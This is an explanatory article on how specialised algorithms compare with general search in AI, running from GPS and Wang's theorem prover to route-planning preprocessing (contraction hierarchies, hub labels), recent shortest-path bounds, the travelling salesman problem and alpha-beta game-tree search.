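# Specialised algorithms and general search as routes to machine intelligence

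## What makes one problem-solving method specialised and another general?

In artificial intelligence, a problem-solving method is a procedure that takes a description of a problem and returns a solution, such as a route, a proof, a timetable or a chess move. Methods differ widely in how many kinds of problem they accept and how much computation they need. Long division solves one kind of problem quickly. Trying every candidate answer until one passes a check works on any problem for which someone can list the candidates and write the check, but it would take too long to be useful on most problems of interest.

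A problem-solving method is specialised when its efficiency depends on structure that only some problems have, and general when it assumes little about the problem and so applies widely. Older writing in the field calls specialised methods "strong" and general ones "weak". The distinction matters to a long-running argument about how to build a machine with the range of human intelligence. One view is that such a machine will have to rely on general search and will therefore be slow. Testing that view requires care with these terms, because the usual labels for particular algorithms are often wrong.

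### States, moves and exponential growth

A sliding-tile puzzle illustrates most of the terms. A square tray with room for nine tiles holds eight, numbered 1 to 8, leaving one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and the state space consists of all the states and the moves between them. Search means finding a solution by generating candidate states, moves or plans and testing or comparing them.

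The player has two moves when the gap is in a corner, three when it is in the middle of a side, and four when it is in the centre. The average over the nine squares is about 2.7, which is the puzzle's branching factor, usually written b. If every state offered exactly b moves, there would be b to the power d different sequences of d moves. The exact number for this puzzle is easy to calculate if the gap starts in the middle of a side. The first two moves can go in eight ways, and every further pair of moves multiplies the count by eight, so there are 8¹⁰, or just over a billion, sequences of twenty moves.

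Most of those sequences lead back to arrangements the player has already seen. Only 181,440 arrangements are reachable, so a program that records the ones it has visited never needs to examine more than that. But a tray with sixteen squares has about ten trillion reachable arrangements.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reduced the idea of a problem to two parts: a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Running the generator until a candidate passes the test is called generate-and-test. The standard example is opening a combination safe. If the safe is well made, no method beats trying the combinations one by one.

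### Two meanings of "heuristic"

In most problems, unlike guessing a safe's combination, information about the problem can reduce the amount of searching needed. Such information is usually called a "heuristic", a word with two senses that writers often confuse.

In the older sense, a heuristic is a rule of thumb. In a survey of the young field of heuristic programming, Marvin Minsky used the word for any trick that makes a problem-solving program more efficient, and he accepted that such a program might sometimes fail. An obvious heuristic for the tile puzzle is to put the tiles in place one at a time and never move a tile that is already in place. This works for tiles 1 and 2, but the player then usually gets stuck, because tile 3 cannot get into its corner unless tile 2 moves out of the way.

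In the newer sense, a heuristic is an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. In a sliding-tile puzzle, one such estimate is the number of rows and columns between each tile's present square and its proper one, added up over all the tiles. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so the total can fall by at most one per move and never exceeds the number of moves needed. When the estimate is never too high, the search algorithm A* still finds a shortest solution. The estimate therefore saves work without giving up certainty, though the older sense of "heuristic" suggests that certainty is lost.

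### Generality against power

In a 1969 article on ill-structured problems, Newell described how a method's generality relates to its power. Bennett and Dietterich continued his programme and kept these terms in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*. Generality is the range of problems to which a method applies, and power is its efficiency in solving them. The more conditions a problem must meet for a method to apply, the fewer problems the method can solve, but the more efficiently it can solve them.

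Bennett and Dietterich proposed a mechanism for the trade-off. A generate-and-test program becomes more powerful when its designer moves knowledge from the test into the generator. To solve 3x + 4 = 19, a naive program substitutes each integer in turn. This is wasteful, but the same generator will work for a quite different equation if someone changes the test. A designer who does the algebra in advance can instead write a generator that produces 5 and stops, which needs no test but is useless for anything else.

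The procedure schoolchildren learn for solving linear equations, which Newell and Simon used as an example, falls between specialised and general methods. To solve AX + B = CX + D, students subtract CX and then B from both sides, and divide by A − C. This works for every linear equation with a single solution. It never requires a choice between alternatives, so its branching factor is one and the number of possibilities does not grow with each step.

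Bennett and Dietterich asked whether every method could be derived from generate-and-test by steps of this sort. They derived the usual procedures for finding all solutions and for finding the best one, then went on to heuristic search and hill climbing (always moving to a better neighbouring state). This mostly worked, but in some places they had to reformulate the test itself, without moving anything into the generator. A second reason not to treat the trade-off as a law is that a badly designed method can gain power without losing generality. In the tile puzzle, keeping a list of visited arrangements greatly reduces the work of searching without narrowing the class of problems that the program accepts, though it uses memory. The trade-off therefore applies only after such easy improvements have been made.

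Newell and Simon used "weak" and "strong" in a related sense. Weak methods limit the exponential growth of the search but do not prevent it, and people use them when they know too little about a problem's structure to avoid search. They contrasted linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum within linear constraints, with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. A linear program may take a lot of computation, but each step brings the solution nearer and the search does not branch. They knew of no theory that would make this possible for the travelling salesman problem.

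### The General Problem Solver

The best-known early attempt at a general method was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon developed with the programmer Cliff Shaw from about 1957. Its central technique was means-ends analysis, in which the program finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then chooses an action that reduces differences of that type. If the action is not yet possible, the program first tries to make it possible.

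For example, suppose a monkey is in a room with a box, and bananas hang from the ceiling out of its reach. The goal is for the monkey to have the bananas in its hand. GPS compares the current state with the goal and finds that the hand is empty. A table links that difference to the action of grasping the bananas, which requires the box to be under the bananas and the monkey to be on the box. Meeting these conditions becomes a new goal. The box is in the wrong place, so GPS uses the table to select pushing, which requires the monkey to be beside the box. The monkey is across the room, so GPS selects walking, which has no unmet conditions. GPS applies it and then returns to the earlier goals in turn, producing the plan walk, push, climb, grasp without listing everything the monkey might do.

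An early version of GPS was set up for two tasks, proofs in symbolic logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A later version, described by George Ernst and Newell in a 1969 book, was applied to eleven kinds of task, including the monkey problem, the Tower of Hanoi, water-jug puzzles, some symbolic integration and the parsing of simple sentences.

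These problems were small. Legal crossings in the missionaries puzzle lead to only sixteen positions, and the shortest solution takes eleven crossings, so exhaustive search would solve it instantly. People find it hard because halfway through they have to bring a missionary and a cannibal back to the starting bank, which looks like a step backwards. A method that works by reducing differences has trouble at the same point. GPS also depended on its users more than its name suggests. For every new task, somebody had to describe the states and actions, say which differences mattered most, and supply the information linking differences to actions. The core of the program was general, but much of the knowledge that kept its search short was specific to the task. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) records that after these first programs Newell turned increasingly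 to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of mind.

### Wang's theorem prover

Before the General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a specialised program, the Logic Theorist. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from a theorem using a few rules of thumb, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter they chose.

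The logician Hao Wang applied results from mathematical logic to the same material. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen had formulated the rules of logic so that each rule, read backwards, removes one connective ("and", "or", "not", "if") from the statement to be proved. In "if p, then p or q", for example, removing the "if" leaves "p or q" to be derived from p, and removing the "or" then leaves at least one of p and q to be derived from p. Since p is already assumed, the proof is finished. A statement has a finite number of connectives, so the procedure always ends with either a proof or a demonstration that no proof exists, and it never has to undo a step. In 1960 Wang reported that his program had proved more than 200 theorems of the *Principia* in under three minutes of computing, excluding input and printing.

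Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that Wang's program performed much better than his own. He placed the episode in the dispute over heuristics and algorithms, which he dated from roughly 1955 to 1965. Most computer scientists of the time held that a good program was an algorithm guaranteed to solve its problem, and that a programmer who could offer only rules of thumb had not studied the problem hard enough. Wang's result was excellent evidence for this view.

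The AI researchers answered that their aim was to find out how people solve such problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had already argued in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that a theory should explain which processes human problem solvers use and what mechanisms carry them out. This is a fair defence of the work as psychology, but Wang was still right about the engineering, since somebody who simply wants theorems proved should use his logical procedure. That procedure also had limits. Some of its rules split the task in two, so a long enough statement can still produce an exponential amount of work, and because it works by stripping connectives from logical statements, it can't be used to choose chess moves.

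The same split recurred with MACSYMA, a system that manipulated mathematical expressions for physicists and engineers. It grew out of two AI projects, but according to Newell, its leaders declared that it was not part of AI and treated it as a problem for thorough mathematical analysis. He thought the wider quarrel faded in the mid-1960s, partly because nobody could define the distinction in technical terms. Whether a procedure counts as a heuristic or an algorithm depends on the problem someone wants it to solve and on what that person knows.

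### Search as a theory of intelligence

Newell and Simon cared less about how any single program performed than about what all of them had in common. In their 1976 lecture they proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which turned search from a programming technique into a theory of intelligence. They held that a physical symbol system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". A physical symbol system is a machine that stores and rewrites structures made of symbols, and they counted both computers and human beings as examples.

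Newell and Simon argued that a system with limited computing resources can try only a few possibilities at a time, so its success depends on which ones it tries first. Intelligence, in their view, consists in choosing well what to do next. This requires a problem with some pattern in it, a system that can detect the pattern, and a generator of possible solutions that changes its behaviour accordingly. If solutions were scattered at random, one system could do better than another only by luck. Newell and Simon presented this as a generalisation from twenty years of programs and experiments, compared it to the germ theory of disease, and said they could not prove it.

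Under Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis, a system that knows enough goes straight to its goal and searches extensively only where its knowledge runs out. The hypothesis therefore does not equate intelligence with a large amount of search, or give any reason to expect an intelligent machine to be slow. Newell and Simon noted that chess grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches, while some programs of the time explored a million or more. But the hypothesis may be too broad. If solving a linear equation without making any choices counts as search, then so does nearly any step-by-step computation, and it becomes hard to say what observation would refute the hypothesis.

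They were less cautious about chess itself, judging brute-force search an unpromising way to play well. Seven years later, Newell's own survey described highly successful programs that had emerged by 1975 and examined about a million positions per move.

Newell dated two further disputes to this period. In the dispute over power and generality, from 1965 to 1975, critics complained that each AI program could do only one difficult thing and had no common sense. Researchers turned to toy problems such as the monkey and the bananas, which they would have considered trivial ten years earlier, because they now wanted to understand everyday reasoning. The dispute over search and knowledge ran from 1965 to 1980. As expert systems, programs built around specialists' knowledge, became popular, some researchers announced that knowledge had replaced search as the essence of intelligence.

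Newell disagreed. He wrote that search kept turning up inside the knowledge-based programs, and that where it did not, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. He distinguished two kinds of search. One explores the possibilities of a problem and grows exponentially. The other retrieves information from a memory organised in advance for fast access, and need not grow that way. An intelligent system needs both, since what it retrieves guides its exploration. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in this history, and his defence of search does favour his own work on the Logic Theorist and GPS, but the distinction holds regardless of his motives.

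### Three questions for classifying a method

These disputes all forced a choice between "specialised" and "general", and a single scale from one to the other leaves out too much. It is more useful to ask which problems a method accepts, what structure someone must supply, and how much computation it needs.

Wang's procedure accepted statements of logic, had Gentzen's rules built in, and proved textbook theorems with little computation. GPS accepted a wide range of puzzles, but its users had to supply the differences and actions for each one, and it could handle only small cases. GPS was more general in the problems it accepted, but much less efficient at solving them.

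People most often forget the second question, because the structure can lie in how someone states the problem. Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* examines how the formulation of a problem affects how efficiently a system can solve it. Newell and Simon gave the example of a chequered board of 64 squares with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A program that tries arrangements of dominoes faces a hopeless search. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Describing the board by its colours makes the search through arrangements unnecessary, though Newell and Simon pointed out that finding the right description may take a search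 of its own.

By the first of the three questions, A* is more general than minimax, the basic procedure of game-playing programs, although people tend to label them the other way round. A* runs on any finite graph whose steps have non-negative costs, whether the graph represents a road map, the tile puzzle or a factory schedule. It will even run with an estimate of zero everywhere, though slowly. Minimax requires a game between two players with opposed interests, so it can't be applied directly to finding a proof or planning a delivery round. People tend to think of minimax as general because it needs little more than the rules of the game and a way to score positions. They tend to think of A* as specialised because they meet it in route planners, but the specialised part of a route planner is the information about roads and distances that its designers add to the search.

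## How do route planners find optimal paths in microseconds?

A route planner stores a road network as a graph, in which junctions are vertices and stretches of road are edges, each with a length or a travel time. It finds a route by searching this graph. The state space is small compared with that of the sixteen-square tile puzzle. Western Europe has about 18 million junctions, and a computer can visit all of them in a few seconds. But that is too slow for a service with millions of users. Route planners answer in microseconds by computing facts about the network in advance, so their speed depends on the particular structure of road networks.

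### Dijkstra's algorithm

The standard method is Dijkstra's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. For every junction, the program keeps the length of the shortest route found so far, which is zero for the starting point and infinite for everything else. It repeatedly picks the unsettled junction with the smallest length, marks it as settled, and checks whether the roads out of it give its neighbours a shorter route. A settled junction's length is final because any other route to it would have to pass through an unsettled junction at least as far away, and no road has a negative length.

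Suppose six towns lie along a straight line from west to east, in the order D, C, S, A, B, T. Neighbouring towns are 2 km apart, except B and T, which are 4 km apart. The roads are D–C (3 km), C–S (3 km), S–A (2 km), A–B (2 km), S–B (5 km), A–T (8 km) and B–T (5 km). Some are longer than the straight-line distance because they wind. A driver wants to go from S to T.

| Town settled | Distance from S | New or improved values |
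|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | A 2, C 3, B 5 |
| A | 2 | B falls from 5 to 4, T 10 |
| C | 3 | D 6 |
| B | 4 | T falls from 10 to 9 |
| D | 6 | none |
| T | 9 | stop |

The shortest route is S–A–B–T, at 9 km. The program had found a 10 km route to T after two steps but correctly kept searching, because T was not yet settled. It also settled C and D, which lie in the wrong direction, only because they are nearer to S than T is.

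### A* and admissible estimates

A* reduces this waste by adding an estimate of the distance still to go. It picks the junction n with the smallest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from n to the destination. The estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible for road lengths, since no road is shorter than a straight line.

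In the example, h is 8 for S, 6 for A, 4 for B, 10 for C, 12 for D and 0 for T. After settling S, the program has f(A) = 2 + 6 = 8, f(B) = 5 + 4 = 9 and f(C) = 3 + 10 = 13. It settles A, which lowers f(B) to 4 + 4 = 8 and sets f(T) to 10. It then settles B, which lowers f(T) to 9. That is the smallest remaining value, so the program settles T and stops. It has settled four towns instead of six and never reached D.

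The proof that an admissible estimate gives an optimal route is by contradiction. Suppose the program is about to settle the destination by a route of length L, although a shorter one of length L* exists. The shorter route must contain a junction n that is still waiting, with every junction before it already settled at its correct distance. Then g(n) is correct and h(n) is at most the length of the rest of the route, so f(n) is at most L*. The destination has h = 0, so its f is L, which is larger than L*, and the program would have picked n first. B was such a junction when T had a value of 10.

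If the estimate is only admissible, the program must reopen a settled junction when it later finds a shorter way there. It can avoid this if travelling along a road never lowers the estimate by more than the road's length. Straight-line distance meets this condition too.

However, straight-line distance helps much less on real roads than in textbook examples. Bast, Delling and colleagues explain in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) that drivers usually want the fastest route, so the program has to divide the distance by the highest speed anywhere on the network to keep the estimate admissible. This estimate is usually far too low, so it offers little or no improvement over Dijkstra's algorithm.

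Landmarks give better estimates than straight-line distances. Before any queries arrive, the program picks a few junctions as landmarks and stores their distances to every other junction. Suppose D is a landmark in the example. It is 15 km from T and 8 km from A, so A must be at least 15 − 8 = 7 km from T, because otherwise going through A would give a shorter route from D to T. The true distance is 7 km, and the straight-line estimate was 6 km. Bast and colleagues found that landmarks near the edge of the map work best, though they hardly help on a small but noticeable fraction of queries.

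### Contraction hierarchies

A contraction hierarchy uses the fact that long fast routes tend to converge on a few major roads. During preprocessing, the program ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. If removing a junction would destroy the only shortest path between two of its neighbours, the program adds a shortcut between them with the same length as the lost path. The distances between the remaining junctions therefore never change.

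In the example, suppose the program removes D, C, A, S, T and B in that order. Removing D and then C requires no shortcuts, because each has only one neighbour left when it is removed. Removing A would break the 4 km route from S to B, and the direct road is 5 km long, so the program adds a 4 km shortcut from S to B. No other pair of A's neighbours needs a shortcut, and the later removals don't require any.

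To answer a query, the program puts all the roads back, keeps the shortcuts, and searches from both ends at once. Each search may only move to junctions that were removed later, meaning more important ones. The only such move from S is to B, at 4 km, and the only one from T is also to B, at 5 km. The searches meet at B and give the correct total of 9 km without examining A. To list the roads, the program replaces the shortcut with S–A–B.

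The upward searches always find the shortest distance because the most important junction on a shortest route is reachable from both ends by upward moves. But the searches cannot stop as soon as they meet. From A to T, they may first meet at T, on the direct 8 km road, before finding the 7 km route through B.

Finding the best order in which to remove junctions is too hard on a large network, so programs use heuristics in the older sense of rules of thumb, such as preferring junctions whose removal adds few shortcuts. A bad order slows queries, but the routes they return are still optimal.

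### Hub labels

Hub labels eliminate the search through the graph at query time. For each junction, the program stores a label that lists other junctions, called hubs, and their distances from it. The labels of any two junctions must share at least one hub that lies on a shortest route between those junctions. A query adds the two distances for each shared hub and returns the smallest sum.

The junctions reached by an upward search in a contraction hierarchy can serve as a label's hubs. In the example, the label of D contains D at 0 km, C at 3 km, S at 6 km and B at 10 km. The label of T contains T at 0 km and B at 5 km. They share only B, so the distance from D to T is 10 + 5 = 15 km. If all labels list their hubs in the same fixed order, the program can compare two labels in a single pass. On a network with one-way streets, it keeps separate labels for outward and inward journeys.

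### What preprocessing buys

Bast and colleagues compared these methods on a road network of Western Europe with 18.0 million junctions and 42.5 million one-way road segments. They weighted each segment by travel time, picked pairs of junctions at random, and ran each method on a single core of a server processor.

| Method | Preprocessing | Memory | Junctions scanned | Average query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
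| Dijkstra | none | 0.4 GiB | 9,326,696 | 2.195 s |
| Dijkstra from both ends | none | 0.4 GiB | 4,914,804 | 1.206 s |
| Contraction hierarchy | 5 min | 0.4 GiB | 280 | 110 µs |
| Hub labels | 37 min | 18.8 GiB | none | 0.56 µs |
| Table of all distances | 145 h 30 min | about 1.2 million GiB | none | 0.06 µs |

A contraction hierarchy is about 20,000 times as fast as Dijkstra's algorithm here, and hub labels are nearly four million times as fast. All the methods give exact answers. The last row is an estimate for a hypothetical machine, because the lookup table would need more than a petabyte of memory.

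These queries return only the length of the best route. Listing the roads takes longer. In a separate test of contraction hierarchies, it raised the query time from 0.11 to 0.21 milliseconds, still far too short for a user to notice. According to *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024), many systems, including Google Maps, use contraction hierarchies.

Preprocessing is a form of amortisation, which means paying for computation in advance and reusing the result many times. Training a neural network is another. If preprocessing takes P seconds and reduces the time per query from t₁ to t₂, it pays for itself after

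N = P / (t₁ − t₂)

queries. For a contraction hierarchy, P is 300 seconds and each query saves about 2.195 seconds, so N is about 137. Hub labels take about 1,000 queries to recover their cost against Dijkstra's algorithm. Against a contraction hierarchy they need about 17.5 million, since they take 32 minutes longer to prepare and save only 109 microseconds per query.

The break-even figure of 137 queries makes preprocessing look somewhat better than it is in practice. Randomly chosen junctions tend to be far apart, but most real requests are for short trips, on which Dijkstra's algorithm stops after exploring a small area. A planner used mainly for trips across town would need many more queries to break even. The calculation also assumes travel times stay the same, but on real roads they change throughout the day.

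### What specialisation loses

A contraction hierarchy's speed depends on both the road network and the cost function. Finding the shortest route is harder than finding the fastest, because a motorway has no advantage over a country lane of the same length and the hierarchy of roads is less pronounced. In tests by Bast and colleagues, switching from travel time to distance increased the query time from 0.11 to 0.87 milliseconds and preprocessing time on twelve cores from 2 to 12 minutes.

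Turn penalties were harder to handle. The researchers added a 100-second penalty for U-turns and left all other turns free, which makes the problem almost as hard as using the detailed turn data in commercial maps. With a compact table of turns at each junction, preprocessing took 29 minutes and a query took 2.27 milliseconds, about twenty times as long as before. Representing each permitted turn explicitly in the graph kept queries at 0.20 milliseconds but increased memory from 0.60 to 3.14 GiB. Hespe and Sanders (2019) also describe distances and turn penalties as known difficulties for contraction hierarchies. They tried ranking roads instead of junctions, which reduced the number of roads examined but usually made queries slightly slower.

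Customizable route planning is more flexible, but its queries are slower. It divides the map into nested cells with few roads between them, based only on how the roads connect. For a given metric, such as travel time, the program then calculates the lowest total for crossing each cell from one boundary junction to another. A query searches in detail near the start and the destination and uses these precomputed totals to cross the cells in between. When the metric changes, the cells stay the same and only the totals need updating.

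On the network of Western Europe, that update took about 0.37 seconds on twelve cores. Query time hardly varied, at 1.65 milliseconds for travel times, 1.67 with turn penalties and 1.91 for distances. These queries are fifteen times slower than those of a contraction hierarchy on the problem that suits it best, but faster than those of the compact version when turn penalties are included.

Researchers have since applied the same separation to other methods. In a customizable contraction hierarchy, the order of removal does not depend on the costs. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2025) gives a query time of about 300 microseconds for Europe, or roughly half that with an extra processing step. Labels are harder to keep up to date. Koehler, Farhan and Wang (2025), in *Stable Tree Labelling for Accelerating Distance Queries on Dynamic Road Networks*, report that the index for an earlier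 method needed more than 300 GB for the United States. Their own labels store distances only within parts of the network, so a change in traffic affects fewer of them. These labels used about a tenth of the memory and made updates five to seven times as fast on large networks.

Farhan and Koehler (2026), in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*, combine labels with shortcuts and report that this returns whole routes up to fifteen times faster than earlier customizable methods. They also note that if every request has its own cost function, customization usually takes more computation than searching without any preprocessing. Bast and colleagues were more optimistic because graphics processors had cut an update to 36 milliseconds, which they thought was fast enough for personal cost functions. On ordinary processors, customization and plain search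 are fairly close for long trips, since customization takes 0.37 seconds on twelve cores, about as much computation as two runs of Dijkstra's algorithm. For short trips, customization clearly takes more computation, as Farhan and Koehler warn.

These methods would give correct answers on any graph with non-negative costs, but on some graphs they are hardly faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. Bast and colleagues describe a quantity called highway dimension, which is one attempt to define what makes roads special. A network has a low highway dimension if, for any distance r, some set of junctions touches every shortest route of length r or more, with only a few of those junctions in any neighbourhood of radius r. Researchers introduced the idea to explain why existing methods worked so well, and it correctly predicted that hub labels would be fast on roads before anybody had implemented them.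 It is still a conjecture that real networks have a low highway dimension. Preprocessing helps much less with public transport, because timetables make the available connections depend on the time of day.

### Can a general method beat Dijkstra's algorithm?

Researchers have also found faster ways to compute shortest paths on arbitrary graphs without preprocessing. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, the best implementations of Dijkstra's algorithm take O(m + n log n) time, where O(...) describes growth up to a constant factor. The n log n term arises because the algorithm settles vertices in order of distance, and sorting n numbers by comparing them takes time proportional to n log n in the worst case.

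But someone who wants the distances may not need them in order. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) illustrates this with a star, a graph in which every edge joins the source to a different vertex. The distances are the edge lengths, so a program can read them off, while putting them in order would mean sorting an arbitrary list.

In 2023 Duan, Mao, Shu and Yin used this freedom to beat Dijkstra's bound on sparse undirected graphs with a randomised algorithm. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) then did so for directed graphs with a deterministic algorithm that takes O(m log^(2/3) n) time. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a frontier of vertices waiting to be settled, and repeatedly finding the nearest one amounts to sorting them. The new algorithm first extends paths from the whole frontier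 for k steps, in no particular order. This settles every vertex whose shortest path needs only a few more steps. The shortest path to each remaining vertex passes through a frontier vertex that lies on the shortest paths to at least k others, and there can't be many of those. The algorithm keeps only these "pivots" and repeats this on smaller ranges of distance, so it never has to sort the full frontier.

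Progress since then has been rapid. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, found a faster way to choose pivots and reduced the time on sparse directed graphs to O(n √(log n log log n)). Roditty and Kadria (2026), in *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, achieved a slightly better bound for undirected graphs. Gholami and Hajiaghayi claim an expected time of O(m + n log log log n), also only for undirected graphs. That would be very close to the time needed to read the input, but the result is a recent preprint and should be treated as provisional. *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (2026) claims a further gain for directed graphs, but this is also provisional because the paper adapts methods from a draft that it describes as unverified.

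These results matter more to the theory of algorithms than to route planning. For the Western European network, with n junctions and m road segments, m + n log n is about 476 million and m log^(2/3) n is about 355 million. This comparison is rough because the formulas ignore constant factors, but the possible saving is much smaller than the factor of 20,000 from preprocessing.

Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps* that Dijkstra's algorithm is universally optimal for listing vertices in order of distance. This means that for every graph, no correct algorithm has a worst-case running time, over all choices of edge lengths, that is better by more than a constant factor. The proof requires a new kind of heap, the data structure that holds the frontier. Removing a vertex from this heap takes little time if few others have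 entered since that vertex did. The newer algorithms are faster because they do not put the vertices in order, so they do not contradict this result.

### The travelling salesman problem

Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, the travelling salesman problem, is much harder than finding the shortest route between two of them. Shortest-path methods can compute the distances between the cities, but they do not help to choose the order in which to visit them.

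Dijkstra's algorithm needs only one value per junction because the best way to reach a junction does not depend on where the driver goes next. In the travelling salesman problem, the best way to finish the round trip depends on which cities the salesman has already visited. A program that extends partial tours in the same way must therefore keep a value for every combination of visited cities and current city, which is about five million values for 20 cities and more than 10¹⁹ for 60.

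The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. If a method could solve every instance in time polynomial in the number of cities, then every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip along its links that visits each point exactly once, which Richard Karp showed in 1972 to be as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. This becomes a travelling salesman problem if the distance between two points is 1 when a link joins them and 2 when none does. With n points, the shortest tour has length n exactly when the network has such a round trip.

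This rules out a method that is fast on every instance, unless all those other problems are easy too, but specialised programs can still be fast on many of the instances people care about. The most successful exact solvers use linear programming, the technique that Newell and Simon had contrasted with the travelling salesman problem. The solver gives each possible leg of the tour a number between 0 and 1. It chooses the numbers that minimise the total distance, with those at each city adding up to 2, for one leg in and one leg out. Because the solver allows fractions and disconnected loops, the answer may not be a tour, but no tour can be shorter.

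Suppose there are six cities in two groups of three, with distances of 1 within a group and 10 between groups. The linear program first returns two separate triangles with a total length of 6. The solver adds a rule that the legs between the groups must add up to at least 2. The minimum is now two long legs and four short ones, or 24. A tour of length 24 exists, so it must be optimal, and the solver has proved this without listing the alternatives. On larger problems it adds many such rules, and when they are not enough it splits the problem into two, one that includes a particular leg and one that excludes it. Fast rules of thumb supply good tours to compare with the linear program's minimum, which is a lower bound on the length of any tour.

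George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used this approach in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 49 American cities. In 2006 a team including David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook used their solver, Concorde, to find a tour of 85,900 points from a microchip layout and prove it optimal. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong later constructed instances on which Concorde's lower bounds are unusually weak, and the solver needed several days for one with only 200 cities.

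## What does game-tree search achieve, and what does it cost?

In chess, an opponent chooses every second move and tries to spoil the program's plans, so the program can't settle on a single path in advance as a driver planning a route can. It needs a move that holds up against every reply. Game-tree search looks for one by examining the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. The method works for many games and requires little knowledge of any of them, but the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead.

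### Minimax

Call the players Max and Min. A score says how good a position is for Max, and whatever Max gains, Min loses. Minimax gives every position s a value V(s):

- If the game is over, V(s) is the final score, for example +1 if Max has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Min has won.
- If it is Max's turn, V(s) is the largest value among the positions Max can move to.
- If it is Min's turn, V(s) is the smallest value among the positions Min can move to.

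The definition refers to itself, but each step brings the game closer to its end, so a program can work backwards from the final positions. Suppose Max has three moves, Min has three replies to each, and the game then ends.

| Max's move | Scores after Min's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, 5 | 4 |
| B | 2, 9, 6 | 2 |
| C | 8, 3, 5 | 3 |

Max should play A, which guarantees 4. B could lead to 9, the highest score in the table, but Min would never allow it, and B is the worst of the three moves.

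### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can find the best move here by reading only six of the nine scores. Suppose it goes through the table from top to bottom and from left to right. The first three scores give A a value of 4. The first reply to B gives 2, so B is worth at most 2 and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C gives 8, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives 3, so C is worth at most 3 and the program can skip the last reply.

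This technique is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score Max can already guarantee elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score to which Min can already limit Max. The program abandons a position as soon as its value can no longer fall between the two. People do the same when they reject a move after seeing one strong reply. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* quotes John McCarthy's remark that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers nevertheless overlooked the technique.

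How many scores the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it started with Min's reply worth 3 when examining C, it would need only five scores. If it examined B, then C, then A, and left Min's best reply to each until last, it would need all nine.

The program needs at least five scores to show that this position is worth 4. It has to prove that Max can get at least 4 and that Min can prevent Max from getting more. Proving the first takes one good move for Max and all three replies to it, which score 4, 7 and 5. Proving the second takes one good reply to each of Max's three moves, and these score 4, 2 and 3. Both sets include the same 4, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

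The same argument works for deeper trees. If every position has b moves and the program looks d moves ahead, the smallest possible number of final positions, or leaves, is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. The Chess Programming Wiki traces this formula to Michael Levin in 1961. In a tree with three moves per position and a depth of three, which *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* uses as its example, the program needs 11 leaves out of 27.

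Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. To look four moves ahead, two by each player, plain minimax examines 35⁴ = 1,500,625 leaves. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering needs 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449, about one six-hundredth as many. It could look eight moves ahead by examining about three million leaves, twice as many as plain minimax examines for four. With the worst ordering, it saves nothing. Perfect ordering roughly halves the exponent, but the number of leaves still grows exponentially with depth.

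### How programs order their moves

Perfect ordering would require identifying the best move before the search, so in practice programs rely on estimates. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* suggests scoring the positions after each move with a quick estimate and sorting them. Programs can also use the results of earlier searches. Brockington (2000), in *Pawn Captures Wyvern*, describes how chess programs use iterative deepening, in which they search one move ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. Each search starts with the best line from the previous one. The shallow searches are small compared with the last one, and the better ordering usually saves more time than they take. Iterative deepening also means the program always has a move ready when it has to stop.

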